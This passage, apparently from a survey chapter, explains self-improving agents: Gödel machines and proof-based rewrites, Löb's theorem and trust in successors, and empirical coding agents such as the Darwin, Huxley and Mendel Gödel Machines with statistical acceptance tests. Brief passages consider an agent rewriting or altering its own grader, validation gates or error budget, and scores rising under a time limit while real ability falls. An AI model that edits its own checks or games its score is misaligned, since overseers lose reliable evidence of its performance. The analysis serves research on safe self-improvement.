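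The designer still has to choose α by comparing costs and benefits. In the example, α should be as high as possible if each draw costs less than 0.01, and the agent should take the first option it draws if each draw costs more. The theory saves effort by replacing many decisions about how long to think with a single setting, but the designer has to get that setting right. Ortega and colleagues observe that any behaviour is optimal for some objective, so maximising their formula doesn't show that a choice is good.

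### Ways of ending the regress

A designer can optimise the program before the agent starts work, as in the search for a bounded-optimal program, so that design time doesn't delay the agent's actions. The computation used for design can also be spread over many copies. If a separate machine spends *K* steps on an improvement that *N* copies then use, the improvement is worthwhile when each copy runs for more than *K*/(*Ng*) steps. A single agent took 1,100 steps to recover the computation spent on the earlier improvement, but 1,000 copies would recover it after one step each.

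The designer still has to decide when to stop designing, but usually has less time pressure than the agent and a better chance of noticing a mistake. Offline design works less well when the agent meets situations the designer did not foresee.

Another option, Mongin observes, is for a firm to optimise up to some level and keep that answer at all higher ones. This ends the regress, though the result may be very inefficient. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, gives a reason to think that stopping can be rational. A person need not find the option with the highest utility if the decision is not important enough to justify the effort. That excuse would no longer apply if finding the option took little effort, so better tools raise the standard that a person has to meet.

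It is usually better to stop adding levels early. A level can save at most the time that the levels below it waste, which was 2.6 minutes for the shorter job in the planning example. The number of trials tends to multiply with each level, because testing a method of choosing methods means trying each method it might choose. With five candidates at each level, one level takes 5 trials, two take 25 and three take 125. But the benefits do not have to shrink. For the longer job, the same extra level could save 48 minutes, so where to stop depends on how much time is at stake.

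The agent can also use one procedure for everything, including improving that procedure. The higher levels of the regress are much alike, so a program that is good at finding better programs may as well search for a better version of itself. Any improvement it finds then makes later ones quicker to find. If a 10 per cent improvement also speeds up the next search by 10 per cent, that search takes 91 steps instead of 100, and its break-even horizon falls from 1,100 steps to 1,000.

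He found only limited signs of this in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents that edited themselves produced working versions more often than the original agent did when it edited its descendants. But in the main run, better agents did not make better edits. The estimated relation was slightly negative, perhaps partly because better agents had fewer failures left to fix.

An agent that uses a single procedure still leaves part of its work unexamined. It makes many quick choices while it runs and can't apply its full method to each one. If it makes 100 of these choices a second and needs a second to review one, it can check at most 1 per cent of them, so it has to judge how well it makes them from a sample. It also starts with a designer-written rule for accepting changes. If that rule is poor, the agent may replace a good procedure with a worse one, and may then use the worse procedure to change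 the rule.

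## Accepting a rewrite because it is proved better

A strict safeguard against harmful rewrites is to accept only those proved to raise expected utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a design for a machine that does this. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself.

### The axioms and the initial program

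The machine runs only once, over a series of time steps. Its initial program has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary planning or learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that changing the program would be worthwhile.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the program, which describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
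- the rewards the machine can receive and the costs of computing and acting
- the environment, for example as one of a set of probability distributions over what happens after each action
- the initial program, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
- arithmetic and probability theory.

The program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, using the same technique that lets a program print its own source code. The searcher can work out from the axioms what a piece of code would do and how long it would take. It can also read the machine's current memory and add the contents to a proof, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

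### The target theorem and the switch

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only with an axiom, a rule of inference or an observation of the memory, so they can't insert an unsupported step. Each program can also write code called *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the searcher.

A proof succeeds if it ends in a target theorem, which has the form

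*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(don't switch at time *t*₁).

The left side is the expected utility of running *switchprog* at *t*₁. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the program alone while the searcher keeps looking for other rewrites. The theorem specifies a time because a switch that is worthwhile at step 5,000 may not be by step 6,000. A short routine checks that *t*₁ has not passed, waits until then and hands control to *switchprog*.

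### The global optimality theorem

The machine accepts the first rewrite it can prove useful. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite. In this sense, the machine does not miss a large gain by taking a small one.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may switch later, so the right side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would later find, less the time spent finding it. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from true axioms.

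The left side similarly includes everything the new program will do, including any changes it makes to itself, so a single proof covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the regress of levels, because the machine needs no separate procedure to supervise its self-improvement.

The result depends on the axioms, the utility function and the searcher. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument holds only if they are also true. Consistent axioms that overstate a reward can lead to a valid proof in favor of a harmful switch. The machine judges a rewrite by its present utility function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. It compares the rewrite only with what its own searcher would find, so the standard is low if the searcher is poor.

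### A rewrite that speeds up search

Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left. Each decision earns a reward of 1 and takes 100 steps, 80 of which are spent searching through possible actions. A proposed rewrite would cut this search to 40 steps, so each decision would take 60. Installing it would take 1,000 steps, leaving 999,000. If proof search takes no time away from decisions, the machine will make 10,000 decisions without the rewrite and 999,000 / 60 = 16,650 with it.

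One way to prove the target theorem is to establish that:

1. the new code chooses the same action as the old code in every situation that can arise
2. it takes at most 40 steps on this hardware
3. installing it takes at most 1,000 steps and changes nothing else
4. extra decisions continue to earn rewards
5. the old program would not have gone on to do something better.

The first three are facts about code and hardware, the fourth is about the environment, and the fifth depends on the searcher. Suppose the searcher would find a second rewrite after 100,000 more steps, which cuts a decision to 40 steps and also takes 1,000 steps to install.

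| Course of action | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 10,000 |
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 16,650 |
| Wait for the second rewrite | 23,475 |
| Switch now, keep the searcher and switch again | 24,125 |

The target theorem is true if the first rewrite keeps the searcher and false if it deletes the searcher, in which case the machine must reject the rewrite. Without identifying the second rewrite, the proof can show that the searcher will make the same later changes at the same times whether or not the machine makes the first rewrite, and that the first rewrite makes the machine decide faster until then. As Schmidhuber points out, the machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either, and limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones.

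If the searcher would never have found the second rewrite, waiting would be worth only 10,000 decisions. The machine could then accept the rewrite that deletes the searcher. That choice would be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, although a much better program exists.

### The cost of finding a proof

Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program *w* a probability P(*w*), which is lower for longer programs. In round *i*, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*) for up to 2^*i* × P(*w*) steps. If a program needs *f* steps to write its proof, the whole search takes fewer than 4*f*/P(*w*) steps.

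This search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. Suppose the programs use ten equally likely instructions. A program of nine instructions has a probability of one in a billion. If it writes its proof in 1,000 steps, the search may take 4 × 10¹² steps, or just over an hour at a billion steps a second. For a program of 15 instructions with the same running time, the search may take about 127 years.

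The machine can reduce the computation it spends searching for proofs by improving the searcher and reusing methods that worked before, but it has to find its first improvement with the original searcher. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a designer can start with a better one. Automated provers have become far stronger since 2003, which makes this objection less serious than it was.

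Proofs can also save time. An agent that tested a policy for its whole life would have no time left to use the result, but it can check a proof about the policy quickly.

### The need for a correct model of the environment

A better prover can't correct a false axiom. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine starts with a general method that needs a very long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. The machine may also delete its proof searcher to save time. If the axiom about the lever is wrong and the rewards stop, the machine no longer has a searcher to help it recover.

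A designer can lower this risk by assuming less, such as only that the environment belongs to some broad class, but the machine can then prove less. If the axioms allow that extra decisions might do harm, the machine may be unable to prove that faster search is useful. Schmidhuber's reply to the problem of uncertainty is that proofs can be about probabilities and expected rewards, as many proofs in machine learning are. Such proofs cover uncertainty that the axioms describe, but not an environment outside the class they allow.

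### Improvements that are true but unprovable

Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove every true statement if it contains arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. A Gödel machine therefore ignores some rewrites that would help it. Schmidhuber argues that humans could not do much about such rewrites either. His argument is only partly convincing, because engineers often adopt a program that tests better without proving anything about it.

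*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes the limitation precise. It studies a gate, a program that compares a current program *p* with a candidate *q* and always returns "accept" or "reject". Each of these two programs scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both, and they provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

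To see why, let *p* score 0, and let *q* be a program that runs the gate on *p* and *q*, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts *q* and 1 if the gate rejects it. In the first case *q* is no improvement, and in the second the gate has missed an improvement. Such a *q* always exists because a program can refer to its own code.

A gate that accepts only proved improvements is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list everything the gate accepts by working through all possible proofs, but it couldn't list all the true improvements, because that would require confirming that certain programs never stop. If the gate missed only a finite number, adding them to the first list would produce a complete list of true improvements, which is impossible.

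Random choices don't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict, and that program would be sound and complete. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

These are worst-case results about programs with no time limit. Schmidhuber had already argued that such results matter little for a machine with a limited lifetime. If the list of candidates is finite and each gets at most *T* steps, a gate can run them all, which makes it sound and complete for the score achieved within *T* steps. The self-referential candidate is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than *T* steps.

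But a score measured under a time limit can be misleading. Moser and colleagues describe a case with ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each of five rewrites makes the program fast enough at one task but unable to do another. The score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks the program can solve at all falls from ten to five. Proving that each rewrite is better doesn't prevent this if the utility function counts only tasks solved within the limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a larger time limit.

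### Proving that a learned shortcut is enough

An agent that has trained a fast network to imitate its slow search may want to know when it can stop using the search. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies a simple version of this question, in which a learner asks a teacher about an unknown rule and must prove that it no longer needs the teacher.

Suppose the rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and labels the number 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The teacher labels 3, 5 and 6 as 0, 1 and 1. In binary these numbers are 011, 101 and 110, so the rule could use the last two digits or just the third digit from the right. These two rules label 1 differently. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine the rule.

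This guarantee depends on knowing in advance that only the last three digits matter. Lu proves that no general program can extract the necessary premise from arbitrary code, even when there are only two candidate rules. This adds to Moser and colleagues' result by showing a difficulty that arises before the proof begins. A finite check can be easy once someone supplies the right premise, but there may be no automatic way to obtain that premise.

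### Löb's theorem

A rewrite is harder to approve if the new program will act on proofs it has not yet found. The present program must then show that those future proofs will lead to good actions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, called "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most direct way of building one fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

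Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, if T cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that its own proof of the statement would be reliable.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within T, to □ψ → φ.

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. T can prove that □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ), because ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. It can also prove that □ψ implies □□ψ, because it can verify its own proofs. Combining these, T proves □ψ → □φ.
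3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it also proves □ψ. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption in step 1 means that T proves its own consistency, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

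### Where approval of a successor fails

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the difficulty in an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action for each situation and a component that suggests alternatives. It takes an alternative only if the component supplies a proof in T that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

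Suppose one alternative is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design, whose defaults are at least as good. This looks safe because in every situation the successor takes either its default action or one that T proves to be at least as good, and whatever T proves is true. The successor therefore does at least as well as its defaults.

An engineer who trusts T can make this argument, but the agent has to make it within T, and T can't prove that everything it proves is true. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Adding the missing step as an axiom makes the problem worse, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove that every available action is at least as good as the default, and the agent could justify any of them.

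The obstacle suggests that a Gödel machine may make very few switches. By default, a true Gödel machine carries on with the same suggestion and proof system, and Fallenstein and Soares expect this to make the target theorem very hard to prove. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only to the switches a machine makes.

The "procrastination paradox" shows the danger of an agent trusting its future self too much. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some time, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is never pressed. An agent presses the button at once if it can't prove that its future self is reliable, so any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid reintroducing this problem.

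### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a slightly weaker system than its predecessor. T₀ is an ordinary system, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites the successor uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. The trust covers only statements that a computer-checkable property holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". The claim that the button will eventually be pressed doesn't have this form. Comparisons of total discounted reward can be put in this form if the utilities and discount factors are computable, because the rewards after a distant time can add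 only a small, known amount.

The 2013 paper *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests another approach, letting the successor prove theorems but not act. This might mean protecting some of the machine's code from rewriting. The restriction makes the successor easier to trust, but the machine loses the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite any part of its code.

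One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid this. An agent that uses such a logic must give up some familiar assumption about what it knows or believes.

Stuart Armstrong observed that reasoning with probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem. But Fallenstein and Soares note that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues suffered from almost the same procrastination paradox. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises the possibility of a "heuristic estimator", which would revise its estimates based on arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator could plausibly trust itself, but nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how it would work.

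### Trusting choices that nobody can predict

A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program could play those moves itself, so the stronger program would add nothing except perhaps speed. A successor that makes better decisions will therefore make some that its predecessor can't predict. Even where prediction is possible, working out the successor's choice in every situation beforehand would mean doing all the computation the successor is supposed to do later, plus more for situations that never arise.

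The predecessor has to judge the successor by how it chooses, just as a spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without knowing which moves they will play. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for trusting a future self to use its intelligence for the present agent's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, treats this as a requirement for an agent to reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Ordinary Bayesian decision theory offers little help, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results up to 2019 covered only limited decision procedures, such as ones that aim for a good enough outcome.

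*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives preliminary results for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent in this version never has to trust a later decision, because a single calculation at the start settles every choice.

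In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices. This can cause coordination problems. Suppose the agent chooses a red or green button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will choose red, although green both times would be better. Such an agent might have reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent has no such reason if coordination problems are absent, but they find the result unsatisfying because it follows mostly from that assumption. They then examine narrower assumptions, such as self-modifications that change only one later choice.

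### Implementations

Schmidhuber left open which theorems a designer should supply as axioms to make a Gödel machine practical. Some work has addressed parts of the problem, including a method for reflection in HOL that Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published in 2015. Reflection concerns how a formal system can reason about itself, and HOL is a logic used in proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) assesses the method.

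Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, draw on the theory of self-reproducing programs to construct programs that simulate their own code and use the results to modify it. Under their definition of equivalent rewrites, these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines, so the global optimality theorem applies to them too. To modify itself this way, a program needs a usable description of every part it might change and the ability to change it. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have this access. They also prove that no program can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement, so a program with complete access would still need evidence.

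The Darwin Gödel Machine and other recent systems named after Schmidhuber's design don't require proofs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes how developers of systems built on language models generally use empirical tests in place of proofs that would be too hard to find.

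## Accepting a rewrite because it tests better

The practical alternative to a proof is to run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and keep the new one if it scores higher. This needs no axioms about the environment, but the tasks are only a sample of the program's future work, and the scores depend partly on luck. Since 2025, several groups have built coding agents that revise their own code this way.

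These agents mostly rewrite the scaffold around their language model and leave the model unchanged. One of the simplest is SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as testing its versions on benchmarks and using the best one to write the next. One part of the agent studies past results and proposes a change, another implements it, and a separate check follows.

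SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. According to *UTBoost* (2025), this benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, which professional developers checked for clear descriptions and suitable tests. SICA's developers struggled to get the agent to think of changes that were both new and workable, and poor early ideas could affect the rest of a run.

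### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that always builds on its best version can get stuck, because a change that lowers the score now may make a better version possible later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore keep an archive of agents. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
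2. A reasoning model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A new agent can therefore survive with a lower score than its parent. The best agent's line of descent included two such drops. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, which are outside the code they edit.

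Testing happens in stages to save computation. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two then attempts another 140.

The main run raised the best score on the SWE-bench subset from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 rounds. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and took about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

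The 50 per cent comes from the same tasks that the system used to select agents, so it is probably too high. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 200 tasks.

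### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still be bad at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, choose which agent to modify by the results of its clade, which means the agent and all its descendants. They estimate an agent's potential as

successes / (successes + failures),

counting every test that any member of the clade has taken.

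Suppose that agent A passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants passed 15 of 60. Agent B passed 10 of 20 and its descendants passed 42 of 60. A scored higher than B individually, 60 per cent to 50, but A's clade passed 34 per cent of its tests while B's passed 65 per cent, so the Huxley machine would usually modify B.

The method draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's score, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there have been fewer tests, so a new agent with few results can be chosen even if its clade score is not the highest. The method also runs tests one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing does not use up a full set.

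The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with agents' long-term potential on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures that SICA and the Darwin machine use had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine's best agent scored 56.7 per cent. The best agents from the two earlier methods scored 53.3 and 50 per cent, so the lead over the better of them was only two tasks. The saving in computation is more impressive, since the Huxley machine used less than half as many processor hours as the Darwin machine.

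Wang and colleagues also prove that exact knowledge of a clade's future would be enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber had to account for the resources used to find proofs in his design, so the result covers a much easier problem.

### Learning from comparisons

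The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit to the Huxley design. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In the other, it compares its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. Both reuse logs from earlier tests, so they need no additional testing.

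Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel machines with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same original agent, and the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. For the last two rows, they took the scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested them without further changes.

| Test | Original agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
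| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Mendel machine leads by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified but by about nine on Polyglot, and its agent also scored 93.3 per cent on the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks. On the smaller Polyglot test, the machine reached 79.7 per cent without the comparisons between tasks and 74.6 per cent without the comparisons between agents. Liu and colleagues had the budget for few repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these results would vary.

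### Gains from the loop and gains from the model

The Mendel machine's original agent scored 68.3 per cent before any edits, well above the 50 per cent that the Darwin machine reached after 80 rounds. Much of the difference between the two systems' final scores therefore comes from this higher starting score, probably due to the newer model, rather than from how the systems rewrite themselves. Scores rose quickly across the field in these years. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems passed 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70 per cent by late 2025.

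*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving agents by whether they update the model or the scaffold. A tester can measure how much each contributes by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this by running the original and evolved scaffolds with three models. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench tasks solved.

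| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 59.5 | 33.0 |

The rewriting loop added 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moving to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added nothing with the original scaffold but 9.5 points with the evolved one, so the effect of changing models depended on the scaffold. The evolved scaffold gained only 10 points with o3-mini.

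The Mendel scaffold also worked with other models. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45 to 75 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 50 to 66.7 per cent. These gains are larger than the 10 points it added to Qwen3.6, the model it evolved with, perhaps because the original scaffold did not suit the DeepSeek models well.

### Sample sizes and false acceptances

Most edits change a score by much less than these totals, and small changes are expensive to detect. Suppose that the old version solves a proportion *p*₁ of tasks and the new one solves *p*₂. By the usual convention, a test should have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Each version then needs about

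(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent trials. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 50 and 52 per cent | 9,800 |
| 50 and 55 per cent | 1,560 |
| 50 and 60 per cent | 385 |
| 50 and 70 per cent | 90 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With 60 tasks, a tester can reliably detect only differences of at least about 24 points, and with all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 9 points. Reliably detecting a two-point gain from a single edit would take 19,600 trials across both versions, about four times as many as testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each.

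Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because only the tasks where their results differ provide evidence. In the Darwin machine's main run, a typical edit changed the result on about 13 tasks in 58, or 22 per cent. At that rate, detecting a two-point gain takes about 4,400 shared tasks. Running the same 500 tasks many times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but the result may still be specific to those tasks.

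Repeated testing creates a further problem. If each useless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a hundred of them produce about five false acceptances, and the chance of at least one is 99.4 per cent. (The convention above counts errors in both directions, so only half of its 5 per cent would be false acceptances. Allowing the full 5 per cent for false acceptances reduces the 9,800 trials to about 7,700.)

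The share of accepted changes that are useless depends on how many of the proposed changes are real improvements. If 10 changes in 100 are real improvements and the test detects 80 per cent of them, it accepts on average 8 good changes and 4.5 useless ones, so over a third of the accepted changes do nothing. Lowering the chance of a false acceptance to 0.05 per cent per change would keep the chance of accepting any useless change among the hundred below 5 per cent, but each version would then need about 21,300 trials to detect a two-point gain.

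### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A self-improving agent may not know in advance how many changes it will test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by giving the agent an error budget δ for its whole life and spending part of it on every test. One of their schedules gives the *k*th test a false-acceptance probability of at most

α_*k* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

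If δ is 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. These amounts never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests there are.

The agent can use development data to search for promising changes by any method. Once it has chosen a change, it freezes the current and changed procedures, sets aside the next part of the budget, and compares the two on fresh data. It adopts the change only if the change passes this test. Failed tests also use up their part of the budget.

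The probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's true score never falls. The proof adds up the probabilities of a false acceptance at each test. Later tests may depend on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

This relies on several assumptions:

- The confirmation data are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and the agent did not use them to choose the change.
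- The measure of success stays the same throughout.
- The agent installs exactly the version that it tested.
- The agent can't alter the grader, the confirmation data or the record of the budget.

The guarantee is also weaker than a Gödel machine's. It covers only how two versions compare on a fixed measure, not whether the new version will be better at finding later improvements. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will find any improvements, since an agent that rejects every rewrite satisfies it.

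Later tests need more data, but the increase is gradual. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is always sufficient for one simple kind of test. To detect a two-point gain with 80 per cent power, this size is about 51,000 paired trials for the first test and 113,000 for the hundredth. More efficient kinds of test can need far fewer trials.

The budget can still stop improvement. Suppose no test can give a *p*-value (the probability that a useless change would do at least this well by luck) below one in a million. Then, with the schedule above, no change can pass after the 223rd test. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the agent ever accepts is finite.

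In one simulation, a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals. When it accepted any change that did better on eight trial tasks, it made a false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs and finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7 per cent compared with 75.8), but it needed 8.9 times as many trials. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each change did equally well with fewer trials.

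In other simulations, the ordinary test led to a false acceptance in 3 to 4 per cent of runs, and the error budget reduced this to 0.2 per cent or less. But final performance was worse with the budget, because the stricter tests rejected more of the useful changes. Nearly all the false acceptances the budget prevented involved changes that made no difference, so they would have done little harm.

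Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. Their program proposed a lower learning rate, trained a new version and compared it with the old one on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version correctly classified 3,941 images that the old one got wrong, and the old one correctly classified 954 that the new one got wrong, so the program adopted the new version. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development data, but the confirmation test showed no gain (each version was right on about 400 images that the other got wrong, 401 and 405), so the program rejected it. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training took about four hours in total. Confirmation takes much more computation for coding agents, which have to solve a software problem in each trial.

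### When repeated selection prevents learning

An agent that keeps rewriting itself can end up with programs so flexible that doing better on the available data is no evidence that they will do better on new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this happens.

Their example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 different points, so one of degree 9 can fit ten points even if the labels are random. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its results. Each step looks useful, but if nothing limits the degree, the VC dimension grows without limit.

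Their main theorem concerns the set of all rules that an agent could reach through its rewrites. If this set has finite VC dimension, enough data will bring the agent close to the best rule in it, whatever the distribution of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution. Limiting the VC dimension of each version's set of rules is not sufficient, because many simple sets can combine into a very flexible one.

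They propose accepting a rewrite only if it passes two gates. The first is a cap *K* on the VC dimension of everything the agent may reach, fixed in advance. The second is an improvement of at least 2ε + τ on separate validation data, where τ is the smallest gain worth having and ε allows for sampling error. Apart from a constant factor, ε is

√((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk of error. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten rewrites.

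The agent may reuse the same validation data for many rewrites, because ε covers every rule under the cap at once. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead takes a new sample for every test. Reusing the data requires a wide margin. If *K* is 10, δ is 0.05 and the constant is 1, 500 examples give an ε of 0.16, so a rewrite has to improve the score by more than 32 points. Reducing this margin to 2 points takes about 130,000 examples.

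These are worst-case results for examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An agent that exceeds the cap loses this guarantee but may still perform well, since large neural networks often generalise far better than such results suggest. It is also unclear how to measure the flexibility of a coding agent that can change its tools, memory and instructions together. If the agent can rewrite the gates, something other than the gates has to protect them.

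### Predicting which edits will help

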